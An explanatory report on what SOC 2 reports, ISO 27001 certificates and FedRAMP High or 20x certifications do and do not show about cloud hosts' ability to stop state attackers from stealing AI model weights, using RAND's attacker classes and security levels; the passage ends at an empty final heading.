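# Security certifications of cloud hosts for AI models, and what they show about resistance to state attackers

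## Cloud hosting of AI models, state attackers and the vetting problem

AI developers often run their most capable models in data centres that belong to other companies. A host is a company whose data centres store or run another company's model. Developers vet a host before they hand over anything valuable, and the host usually responds with certifications, which are formal statements from an outside firm that certain security measures, or controls, are in place. The best known are SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and authorizations under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services. Many kinds of business rely on these documents when they choose a cloud provider, but vetting is harder for AI developers because those who might want their models include state attackers, meaning intelligence services, military cyber units and the groups that work for them.

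### Model weights

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model gives useful output. To answer a request, a computer loads the weights into the memory of its AI chips and combines them with the user's text in a set pattern of multiplications and additions, called the architecture. The arithmetic gives the same result on anyone's machine, so whoever copies the weights can run the model.

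*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, sets out the economics of stealing a model's weights. Besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power and the architecture. Developers find the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. The report gives a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). At that price, GPT-4's training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. These 2024 figures understate what a thief saves, because direct training costs leave out talent and infrastructure, as the report's lead author, Sella Nevo, said in an 80,000 Hours interview (*Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier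 AI models*).

Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. When people use a model through the developer's own service, the developer can watch for abuse and refuse requests. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, observed that people can run openly published weights on their own or rented computers, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. The same is true of stolen weights, and the developer cannot recall them.

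The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and RAND expected that size to make an unauthorized transfer easier to notice or prevent. Defenders still have to monitor transfers, because a connection that carries ten gigabits a second can move a terabyte in about 13 minutes.

### Who hosts the models, and why

Developers rent mainly because they cannot build fast enough. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have the money and credit history to buy chips and build data centres, while younger companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI "have to rely on others for computing power", as Muppidi and Huang write in *Future in motion*. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has signed dozens of contracts with technology giants, chipmakers, data-centre startups and former cryptocurrency miners. It has committed $895.4 billion to computing power and chips through 2045, and it can back out of very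 little of that.

Sales are a second reason. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers buy Claude through existing cloud accounts, and these sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The three companies also develop rival models, so Anthropic is trusting competitors with its most valuable asset.

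Hosts fall into two main groups. The largest cloud companies sell many computing services, of which AI is only one. Amazon, for example, dedicates its Rainier data-centre campus to training and running Anthropic's models, according to Mint's *Explained*. The newer GPU clouds mostly rent out graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation. Nscale is one of them. *Reports* (Kobie, 2026) describes its six-year deal, reportedly worth $45 billion, to supply Anthropic with 460 megawatts of capacity at the Monarch Compute Campus. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists Nscale as a supplier, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

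Some of these hosts are very new. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* that Anthropic signed a six-year, $10 billion contract with Volta, a cloud company that had only just launched. A company that new may have experienced staff and good equipment, but it cannot yet show an assessor (the outside firm that checks controls) a year of records.

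The number of hosts matters because a thief needs only one copy of the weights and can take it from the least secure host, even if the developer guards its main store very well. RAND counts additional, less secure copies of sensitive data as a separate attack path. Anthropic has dozens of contracts, but some cover chips or equipment, so fewer places may hold its weights than the number of contracts suggests.

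Contract terms also affect vetting, because a customer locked into a long contract has most of its bargaining power before it signs. Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, and Mint reported that Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach. If a customer on such terms finds a weakness three years later, it can complain and move its most sensitive work elsewhere, but it must keep paying.

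### What the host secures and what only the host can see

Cloud contracts divide security between the host and the customer under what the industry calls the shared responsibility model. The host secures the buildings, the machines, the internal network and the software that runs the cloud. The customer secures its own code, its employees' accounts, and the settings that control who can read its files. A customer who shares the host's machines and services with others is called a tenant, and the host is responsible for keeping tenants apart.

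How the host and customer divide security work depends on the product. Customers who rent a virtual machine (a simulated computer that occupies part of a real one) update the operating system themselves, while the host does this for those who rent a ready-made database. Anthropic has begun to move from a cloud-only model towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, according to EdexLive's *Anthropic plans $518 billion AI infrastructure spend as non-cancellable cloud commitments mount*. Such arrangements can shift more security work to the developer, though another company may still own the site and employ the guards.

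However the contract divides responsibility, there are usually several layers the customer cannot see. The lowest is the physical site, where anyone who can open a rack can remove a drive, attach a device to a cable or swap a component. The host controls who has that access, because it hires the technicians and guards, picks the cleaning contractor and decides how thoroughly to check their backgrounds. A customer may get a tour but will rarely see the personnel files.

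The hypervisor is the software layer above the hardware that splits one physical machine into several virtual ones and keeps their tenants separate. In an ordinary set-up, it can read everything in a tenant's memory. The tenant's own monitoring tools run on top of it, so they may not detect an intruder who controls the hypervisor. Some hosts remove this layer by renting out whole machines without a hypervisor, but they normally still control the firmware and the small controller that their staff use to restart and repair machines remotely.

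The host also uses management systems to create machines, attach disks, check logins and issue encryption keys. An attacker who controls these systems may not need to break into the tenant's machines, because an instruction to copy a disk looks the same whoever sends it. Some hosts give customers a log of what the host's own staff did with their data, which is useful but relies on the host to record it accurately.

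Encryption closes part of this gap. A developer can encrypt weights in storage and on the network and keep sole control of the keys. But the weights must be decrypted to run the model, and the chips that use them are in the host's building. Confidential computing is the main technical answer. The hardware isolates the memory in use, even from the hypervisor, and gives the customer proof of which code is running before the customer releases its keys. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, but RAND judged in its mid-2024 report that the technology was not yet ready for production.

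Gaps remained two years later. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) noted that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on a protected area in a separate processor. They also noted that commercial chip vendors leave physical attacks out of their threat models. This omission matters because the host's technicians can touch the machines every day.

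### Attacker classes and security levels

Anthropic's stock-market filing lists nation-states, state-sponsored groups and insiders among those who might break into its systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Thiergart and colleagues expect states' incentive to attack to grow as models begin to automate AI research. A state that acquired such a model could speed up its own programme, while a state that could not acquire one might try to hold its rivals back.

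"State attacker" covers a wide range of effort, from a routine operation to a national priority. RAND therefore sorted operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the class with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to research secrets. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

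| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but hold real access | SL3 |
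| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with mixed skills, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, for years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

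An OC5 operation has a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. RAND cites allegations that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations, so a single operation at the top of the scale could cost more than all of North Korea's combined. Even the most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations.

OC4 is the more ordinary worry, since the top states can mount operations of that size more than 100 times a year. If each attempt on a host has a one-in-twenty chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is about 64%. A host that would probably defeat any single operation may therefore still be breached by an attacker who keeps trying, or by one of several who each try a few times.

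The wording of the levels grows more cautious towards the top. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard state operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable, and the group behind the SL5 draft is working towards 2028 or 2029. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the measures proposed for SL3 would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The scale gives buyers and hosts common terms for describing the threat, but it relies on experts to judge which level a set of measures reaches, and their judgement is least reliable for state attackers.

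RAND wrote the security levels for AI developers, so a host does not get a level of its own just by having good data centres. The levels apply to hosts indirectly, because from SL3 upwards a developer's supply chain must be as secure as the developer itself. If a developer keeps weights at a host that can stop only opportunistic criminals, those weights are protected only to SL2, however secure the developer's own offices are.

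### Three questions about a control

A buyer who asks whether a host is secure may be asking whether its controls exist, whether they work as the host describes, or whether they would stop a given attacker.

A cloud host might require managers to review every engineer's access rights each quarter. The host can show that this rule exists by producing the written text and naming the person responsible. To check that the rule is followed, an assessor picks a sample of engineers, asks for the signed reviews and checks that people who left the company lost their access on time. If the host passes both checks, the review will help against an amateur who has found a former employee's password, because the account should be closed. It does much less against an intelligence service that recruits a current engineer, because that engineer needs the access for the job and every quarterly review will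 correctly confirm it. An intruder who steals a working login the day after a review has nearly three months before the next one.

Certifications address the first two questions. Assessors compare a host with a list of controls, and a good assessment can establish that the host does what it claims. Answering the third question requires considering an attacker's budget, skills and reason to persist. The RAND benchmark for SL4 lists about forty requirements in addition to those of the lower levels, and compliance with FedRAMP High, that programme's most demanding tier for cloud services, is one of them. Even if a host holds this authorization, the buyer still has to ask about the other requirements.

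Specialists regard vetting as unfinished work. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what AI security most needed. Protocols for auditing AI companies and their systems ranked seventh in importance. Some of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits, and they disclosed that they could profit from the recommendation. This calls for some caution about the ranking, though RAND had the paper independently reviewed with that conflict in mind.

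Everything that follows is about the third question. Part of the answer comes from how assessors work and who pays them, and much of the rest comes from what happened when state attackers targeted hosts that already held the certificates.

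## What SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates attest

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An accounting firm examines the host's controls and gives an opinion on them, much as it would on a company's accounts. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certifier checks whether the host meets it. Under both schemes, the host decides much of what the assessor will check, so two hosts with equally clean results can differ a good deal in how hard they are to break into.

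### How a SOC 2 examination works

The examination starts from a description of the system, which sets out the services, sites, software and staff that the report covers and the controls that protect them. As the audit firm Linford & Co points out, the host's management is ultimately responsible for this description. Management also has a lot of freedom to decide what the system includes. Under AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020), an examination can cover a whole company, one division, one function or a single type of information.

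Management also chooses which of the five trust services categories the auditor will use. Only security is compulsory, according to Sikich's *How TSC Trust Services Criteria Can Improve Your Business*. A developer storing model weights would want confidentiality as well, because its criteria cover how a host identifies, keeps and destroys confidential information.

The criteria are broad, and each host designs its own controls to meet them. For example, one criterion requires a company to grant, change and remove access according to people's roles. One host might review access every quarter and another once a year. The AICPA lists "points of focus" under each criterion as guidance, but a host does not need a control for every point as long as its controls meet the criterion overall, as Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains.

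For a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the auditor considers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often a year. ANS, a UK cloud company, chose the twelve months to July 2025 for its published Type 2 report (ANS, 2025). When Anthropic signed with Volta, the host was too new to have offered more than a Type 1 report.

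To test a control, the auditor can question staff, watch them work, inspect records or repeat the procedure independently. Questioning alone is weak evidence, so auditors combine it with another method. If the auditor finds a lapse, such as a manager signing the March access review in May, they record an exception beside that test. Management can add a response, which the auditor does not normally check.

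Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitable, as in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Illustrative Type 2 SOC 2® Report* (2023), a model report for cloud companies. A Type 2 opinion also covers whether the controls operated effectively. An exception alone does not require the auditor to qualify the opinion, because another control may have covered the gap. The auditor qualifies the opinion if a problem is serious enough to leave a criterion unmet, and gives an adverse opinion if such problems are pervasive.

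The auditor measures all this against the host's own service commitments. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, lists its commitments in its *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024). They include design principles meant to "appropriately restrict unauthorized internal and external access to data". The auditor has to decide what "appropriately" requires, and the commitment does not name an attacker. The auditor's opinion also offers only "reasonable assurance", meaning high confidence but not certainty.

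### What a sample of 25 can find

A large host may grant thousands of access rights in a year, and auditors check the paperwork for only a sample of them. Suppose, for example, that a host requires a manager to approve each grant beforehand, that it made 10,000 grants, and that the auditor draws 25 at random.

If 1% of the grants break the rule, the chance that all 25 drawn are proper is about 78% (0.99²⁵). If exactly one of the 10,000 grants breaks the rule, the chance of drawing it is 25 in 10,000, or 0.25%.

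| Grants that break the rule (of 10,000) | Chance that a sample of 25 contains none |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 7% |
| 500 (5%) | 28% |
| 100 (1%) | 78% |
| 1 (0.01%) | 99.75% |

An auditor who samples 25 access grants and finds no violations can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 11% of all the grants break the rule. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one bad grant when 1% are bad, the auditor would need to sample nearly 300.

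Samples of this size work for finding common lapses. If managers routinely skip approvals, a few dozen records will probably show it. The approach comes from financial auditing, where a handful of small errors among thousands of invoices rarely matters. But an intruder may need only one account. To have a 95% chance of finding a single bad grant among 10,000, the auditor would have to check 9,500. If the bad grant stayed in place for ten years and the auditor checked a new sample of 25 each year, the chance of finding it would be only about 2.5%.

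Auditors can do better than sampling when software enforces the rule. If the host's system blocks every grant that lacks an approval, the auditor can check that setting and who can change it, which gives evidence about all 10,000 grants. But this still only catches grants that break the rule. An intruder who has taken over a manager's account can approve the request in the normal way, and the grant will pass even if the auditor samples it. An intruder who has forged a login token or planted code in a machine's firmware may not have created any grant for the auditor to sample.

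### Subcontractors and customers

When the examined company is a cloud host, two clauses matter most because they determine whose controls the opinion depends on.

The clause on subcontractors applies whenever a host relies on another company, such as a GPU cloud that owns its chips but rents space in a building where someone else employs the guards. In SOC 2 terms, that landlord is a subservice organization. The host's management can either include the subcontractor's controls in the examination (the inclusive method) or leave them out (the carve-out method) (Blanco-Best, 2022, *Cybersecurity Issues Affecting Health Benefit Plans*). With a carve-out, the host lists the controls it assumes the subcontractor has, and the auditor tests how the host monitors the subcontractor but not the subcontractor's own controls.

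A GPU cloud can therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even if its auditor never checked who can enter the building. Carve-outs make the audit cheaper because the auditor has less to test, and Linford & Co passes this saving on to its clients. They also make sense for a large data-centre operator, which would not want a separate auditor from each tenant and can give every tenant the same report of its own. But the developer then has to get and read that report, which may contain further carve-outs.

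Carve-outs also affect the reports that AI developers give their own customers. OneTrust, a software company that publishes its SOC 2 report, treats its cloud host as a subservice organization. A developer that rents computing power can do the same. A clean report on the developer then does not show how well the host protects the weights.

The other clause covers the customer's side of the shared responsibility model, known in SOC 2 as complementary user entity controls. If a developer leaves a stored file open to everyone in the company, the host's access control has still worked as described. The report should list the customer's duties, which a developer can use as a checklist for its own settings.

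ANS's management includes both conditions in its central claim, which is that the company's controls were enough to meet its commitments if the controls it assumed at its subcontractors and customers also worked. Many readers skip this wording because nearly every report has something like it. But the assumed controls may include the door locks when model weights are stored in a rented building.

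### SOC 3 and the public record

Hosts can share SOC 2 reports with customers, regulators and other interested parties, but the AICPA restricts wider use (CPA Practice Advisor, 2017). Anyone else can usually read only a SOC 3 report, a shorter version that includes the auditor's opinion and management's claims. It leaves out the tests and their results, so readers cannot see any exceptions the auditor found. AWS's *SOC* page offers the SOC 3 report to the public and the SOC 2 report to customers.

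The short version of AWS's report for the year to September 2024 shows how much depends on scope. AWS included Amazon Bedrock, the service through which its customers use AI models from Amazon and other companies, but stated that the models themselves "are not included in the design of the controls". This may only mean that AWS does not vouch for how another company's model behaves, or it could mean that the controls in the report do not cover the stored weights. A developer that supplies a model to Bedrock should ask AWS which it means.

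AWS also left out the account information that customers provide, such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. These details are far less valuable than weights, but a state attacker could use them to work out which of a developer's employees to target.

A report's scope can change during the year it covers. Two regions in the report, one in Canada and one in Israel, were added in February 2024, more than four months into the period. AI companies often move into data centres soon after they open, so a developer should check when its site was added to the scope. AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) announced reports covering 188 services over the year to March 2026.

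A host may also have several reports. According to Google Cloud's *SOC 3* page, Google issues separate reports for a few products, including Bare Metal Solution, which rents out whole machines. A developer that chose this product to avoid sharing a hypervisor would need its report rather than the main one.

### How ISO 27001 certification works

An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages security, which the standard calls its information security management system. To conform, an organization must have "put in place a system to manage risks", according to ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization. IEC (2022), the electrotechnical body that co-publishes the standard, describes the requirements as generic and meant for organizations of any type or size, so a dental practice and a large cloud provider can hold the same certificate.

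ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the ISO 27001 standard, requires the host to begin with a risk assessment of what could go wrong with its information, how likely each event is and how bad it would be. The host then compares each risk with a threshold it has set itself and decides what to do about those above it. For each risk it wants to reduce, it picks controls and compares them with Annex A, the standard's list of 93 controls, to make sure it has not overlooked any it needs.

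The host records the results in a Statement of Applicability, where it lists the controls it considers necessary, why it needs them and whether it has put them in place. It must also give a reason for every Annex A control it left out. The managers responsible for each risk must then accept whatever risk remains.

Annex A lets the host decide many of the details. Its control on access rights, for instance, requires a host to review them according to its own policy, so a host whose policy calls for yearly reviews can satisfy it. The host also chooses which attackers to defend against. It could decide that a determined intelligence service is too expensive to stop, record that it accepts the risk, and still conform to the standard. A certifier can object if the risk assessment is careless or inconsistent, but the standard does not set a minimum level of attacker that every host must be able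 to resist.

Certifiers follow a general standard of their own, ISO/IEC 17021-1, which divides the first audit into two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the host's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage two. In stage two, they look for evidence that the host does what the documents describe. The host must correct any major failure before it gets a certificate. The certifier returns at least once a year for a smaller surveillance audit and carries out a full recertification every three years.

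A government-recognized accreditation body can check the certifier. The Dutch Accreditation Council accredits EY CertifyPoint, which certifies AWS, according to AWS's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022* page. Accreditation gives buyers some confidence that the certifier is competent and follows the audit rules, but the accreditation body does not re-examine the host. A host's certificate also does not cover its customers.

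### What certifiers put on the certificate

EY CertifyPoint (2023) reissued a certificate to AWS that was valid until October 2025. Most of its seven pages are lists of locations, including data centres in 29 cloud regions and more than a hundred smaller sites, but the certificate doesn't include a record of which ones the auditors visited. The rules let certifiers visit a sample of similar sites, so a data centre can be listed even if no auditor went there during that audit.

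The certifier also warns on the first page that, because it works from samples, the certificate is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of AWS against the standard. This is partly ordinary legal caution, but many buyers take a certificate to mean more than that.

The US assessor Schellman certified Microsoft's Azure cloud under ISO 27001 until June 2026. In its *Certificate of Registration* (2024), Schellman warned that ISO 27001 audits are "not designed to detect or prevent criminal activity" or other acts that could lead to a breach, and that nobody should take the certificate as a guarantee against breaches. The certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that Azure can resist state attackers.

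Scope matters here as much as it does in SOC 2. Microsoft's certificate covers the Azure OpenAI Service, which provides OpenAI's models, in the public cloud but not in the separate government cloud. EY CertifyPoint (2024) also certified AWS at the strictest level of Singapore's cloud security standard, but only for six regions. A salesperson could therefore truthfully say that AWS holds that certification while offering a customer machines in a region it doesn't cover.

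### What a careful reader can still learn

Hosts often offer these documents in place of an inspection, so reading them closely may be most of the checking a developer can do. Much of their value is in the detail, which a developer misses by accepting "we have SOC 2" without reading the report.

The developer should first check that the scope covers the specific products and buildings in its contract, and then check the dates. A SOC 2 report describes a period that has ended. Hosts often cover the months since then with a bridge letter, in which management writes that nothing important has changed, but the auditor does not test that claim.

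The most useful part of a full Type 2 report is the list of tests and results. It shows the developer what the host actually does, such as whether an engineer needs a colleague's approval to change a production machine. If the list has no control on firmware or on staff who handle disks, the host may still have one, but the auditor has not tested it and the developer should ask. A late access review noted as an exception in one report matters little, but the same exception in three consecutive reports suggests that the host does not fix problems.

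Hosts must also disclose incidents that resulted from failed controls or caused them to fall well short of their commitments. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) identifies this requirement, which took effect for periods ending after 15 December 2018, as one of two significant additions to the system description. A developer can learn from these disclosures how an attacker got in and how long the host took to notice. However, a host cannot disclose an intrusion it has not found, and skilled state attackers try hard to stay hidden.

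An ISO 27001 certificate gives only the version number and date of the host's Statement of Applicability, so customers need the statement itself to see which controls the host left out and why. The risk assessment would be even more useful, because it would show whether the host considered state attackers. Hosts have good reason to keep it confidential, but a large customer may be able to read it on the host's premises before signing a contract.

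All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) describes allegations by anonymous former customers of the compliance start-up Delve that it fabricated SOC 2 reports. Delve denies the allegations, which remain unproven. A developer can at least check that the audit firm is licensed and that the tests described in the report are specific to the host's systems.

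## How FedRAMP High authorization works and what changed in 2026

FedRAMP gives cloud hosts less freedom than SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which let them write most of their own controls. The programme sets one list of controls for the cloud services that US agencies use, and fixes many of the details. Most of the controls come from NIST SP 800-53, the government's catalogue of security controls. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the programme. High is FedRAMP's most demanding tier.

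### What "High" measures

US agencies rate their systems by the harm a breach would cause, using a 2004 federal standard called FIPS 199. The standard covers three kinds of failure. Someone might read information they should not see (confidentiality), someone might alter it (integrity), or people might be unable to reach it when they need it (availability). For each kind, the agency rates the system Low, Moderate or High, depending on whether the harm to its work, its assets or individuals would be limited, serious, or "severe or catastrophic". The system as a whole takes the highest of its three ratings.

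A system's likely attackers don't affect whether it is rated High. A system that dispatches ambulances could be High because people might die if it stopped working, even if no intelligence service has any interest in it. Many controls in the High baseline therefore deal with backups, spare sites and disaster recovery, which do little to stop a spy. A host cannot convert a High rating into one of RAND's security levels, because High is based on the value of the data and the system, while RAND's levels are based on the attacker's budget and skills.

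When FedRAMP last revised its baselines, it chose controls partly by scoring them against a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders had used. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, a 2024 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), later told FedRAMP to concentrate on the controls that reduce risk most and to base them on "real-world threat assessment". But a control that counters a known technique may not stop an attacker who has a hundred people and a year to find another way in.

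AI developers also have to rate their model weights themselves, because agencies rate government information, which does not include a private company's weights. A developer that rents space in a High environment gets the security controls, but no official has considered how much harm the theft of its weights would cause.

### What the High baseline adds

FedRAMP's current baselines, called Rev5, follow the fifth revision of the NIST catalogue. As published in 2023, the High baseline has 410 controls, compared with 323 for Moderate and 156 for Low. Some articles and sales material still give 421 for High, which was the count under the previous revision. FedRAMP (2026) consulted on changes to the Rev5 baselines in March 2026, so the count may change again.

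Some of the controls that High adds concern physical security, which a tenant cannot inspect. A Moderate host must control who enters its data centre, while a High host must check people again at the rooms or cages that hold the equipment. A High host must also compare its computer logs with its records of physical access, which could reveal that someone logged in at a machine-room console as a colleague who was not in the building. It also needs a programme to protect equipment against tampering, such as altered firmware or swapped components.

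Other controls apply to both tiers but are stricter at High. High hosts must review privileged accounts (those with administrator powers) every month, while Moderate hosts must do so every quarter. The shorter interval leaves an intruder less time to use a stolen login, but it doesn't make a recruited insider easier to detect.

### From security plan to monthly reports

A host that wants a High authorization under Rev5 begins by writing a system security plan, often hundreds of pages long. The plan defines a boundary around the services and sites the host wants to include and describes how the host meets each control inside it. As with SOC 2, the assessment covers only what is inside the boundary, so a host can truthfully advertise FedRAMP High for its government region while its commercial regions have a lower authorization or none.

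An outside assessor, which FedRAMP calls a third-party assessment organization, then tests the controls. It interviews staff, inspects settings and records, runs a penetration test and writes a report that rates each weakness it finds. The host writes a plan of action that lists each unfixed weakness and a date for fixing it.

Next, an agency that wants to use the service reads the package. A senior official at the agency decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if so, signs an authorization to operate, which covers only that agency. FedRAMP then reviews the package and lists the service on its public Marketplace. Other agencies that want to use the service still sign their own authorizations, but they are supposed to presume that the existing assessment is adequate.

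This reuse avoids much duplicated work, but it spreads the first agency's mistakes. According to a ProPublica investigation, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, found that agency reviews were sometimes poor, and FedRAMP went on to authorize many of the packages despite missing details. Agencies could also deploy a service while FedRAMP was still reviewing it, so several might already depend on it by the time reviewers raised doubts, as they did about Microsoft's GCC High.

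After authorization, the host scans its systems every month and sends agencies the results with an updated plan of action. The assessor returns each year to test a selection of the controls. Under the older rules, the host had 30 days to fix a high-risk flaw, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one. *FedRAMP Seeks Input on Updated Continuous Monitoring Requirements* (Smith, 2026) describes how hosts share this monitoring data with their agency customers. A private developer has no automatic right to the data and should ask for access before signing a contract.

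FedRAMP also tests whether providers respond to the kind of message it would send in an emergency. In the results it published in April 2026, 88% of High systems had responded, compared with 80% of all systems (FedRAMP, *Testing readiness unpacking the security inbox results*, 2026).

### The Defense Department's Impact Levels

The Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's baselines. It assigns each service an Impact Level under its cloud security guide, again based on the information the service holds. The department no longer uses levels 1 and 3, and level 2 covers public and other low-sensitivity information.

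| Level | Information | Who may share the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled data | Government and some other tenants, kept apart by software |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including that of national security systems | Federal government tenants, on machines physically separate from everyone else's |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Federal government tenants, on machines also separate from unclassified systems |

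Levels 5 and 6 restrict who can share the host's infrastructure, as well as adding controls. A criminal with a stolen credit card therefore cannot rent a virtual machine beside the target and try to break out of it. Level 6 also requires the host's administrators to hold security clearances. These measures would help protect model weights, but a developer generally cannot buy space in a government-only environment to serve its commercial customers, so it would have to ask for similar separation in its own contract. A host's level 5 authorization shows that it can provide such separation somewhere, but gives little information about the machines it offers to everyone else.

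### The 20x route

FedRAMP announced 20x, a replacement for Rev5, in March 2025 and opened it widely in the summer of 2026. The Consolidated Rules for 2026 govern both routes. Providers could adopt the rules from 4 July and must follow them from 1 January 2027, according to FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* (2026), though some rules have different dates.

The two routes differ mainly in their evidence. Under Rev5, a host explains in writing how it meets each control. Under 20x, it reports against Key Security Indicators, which are short statements of a result, such as "every user logs in with a phishing-resistant method." The host can write a program that queries its login system and counts the accounts that fall short. A similar program could check every access grant every few days instead of a small sample, but it would still pass a grant that an intruder approved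 from a manager's account.

The host also chooses how to meet each indicator, since the rules largely expect providers to define and justify their own security methods, according to the law-firm summary *Time For A Change* (Mondaq, 2026). This brings FedRAMP closer to SOC 2. If the host's checking program skips the accounts that software uses to log in, for example, it will return a clean result every time until someone reads the code. The assessor therefore has to examine the checks themselves instead of reading descriptions, which takes different skills.

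### What a certification class claims

In May 2026, FedRAMP officially replaced the term "authorization" with "certification" and began using classes instead of impact levels (FedRAMP, *Changelog*, 2026). Class A is a new entry tier, while Classes B, C and D roughly correspond to Low, Moderate and High. Many hosts and contracts still use the old names.

FedRAMP decided to accept a SOC 2 Type 2 report as the starting point for a 20x Class A certification. It acknowledged the limitations of SOC 2 and intends Class A to be temporary, for pilot projects. It ruled out using SOC 2 reports this way for the higher classes, so a host with an excellent report still has to satisfy all of FedRAMP's own rules to reach Class B.

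FedRAMP says its classes show the depth of the information in a provider's package, "not the 'security level' of your product", so Class D products are not necessarily the safest. The higher classes do impose stricter duties, including faster repairs, so a host that fulfils them is probably harder to attack than one that does the minimum for Class B. But FedRAMP does not compare products in this way, and it does not name an attacker that a Class D service should withstand.

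AI companies have been quick to use the new route. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported that the AI search company Perplexity had earned the first full Class C certification. OpenAI's ChatGPT held one from the pilot phase, and Anthropic had a product among nearly 100 that had begun the process. These certifications cover services the companies sell to agencies, and a developer may train its next model elsewhere. FedRAMP has at least made the chain of suppliers easier to follow. Since November, its Marketplace has listed the outside resources each product relies on and whether they are FedRAMP certified.

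No service had a 20x Class D certification by early November, so any host that currently claims FedRAMP High obtained it under Rev5. FedRAMP published proposed requirements for a Class D pilot in October and planned to start the pilot by March 2027. It will stop taking new Rev5 applications on 11 June 2027 and plans to end existing Rev5 certifications by 31 December 2028. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes compliance with FedRAMP High, and anyone who uses the benchmark after Rev5 certifications end will have to decide whether 20x Class D is an adequate substitute.

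### Who decides whether a service is secure enough

OMB's 2024 memo replaced the 2011 memo that created FedRAMP. OMB wanted an "expert program that can analyze and validate the security claims" of cloud providers. It also expected FedRAMP to examine complex architectures and encryption schemes, which takes specialists and time.

GSA has since described a narrower role for FedRAMP. It told ProPublica that the programme should make sure agencies have enough information to judge a cloud service's security themselves, and that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough".

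As GSA says, agencies make the final decision, and their own officials have always had to accept the risk. They can still depend on FedRAMP to check whether a provider's claims are true. OMB called helping agencies choose cloud services FedRAMP's primary purpose, but it also asked for that check, which GSA's description leaves out. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote OMB's memo, told ProPublica that the public does not expect FedRAMP to call itself "just a paper-pusher" after a security failure.

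The check matters more under the new programme route, which lets a provider apply directly to FedRAMP without an agency sponsor, so no agency has reviewed the package first. According to the copy of the memo that FedRAMP publishes, the director's signature on such an authorization indicates that FedRAMP assessed the service's security and found that it met the requirements. FedRAMP opened this route to 20x Classes A, B and C, and in a few cases to Rev5. Class D still needs an agency sponsor, so a High service gets at least one review by an agency that will put its own data there.

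FedRAMP has few people to do expert reviews. ProPublica reported that it had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, the lowest in a decade. It completed 144 authorizations in the 2025 fiscal year, or roughly six per employee. ProPublica also reported that former staff now considered the programme little more than a rubber stamp; GSA replied that the programme had strengthened its oversight. Agencies often lack reviewers too, so much of the system depends on providers' statements and on assessors paid by the providers.

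### The case for speed

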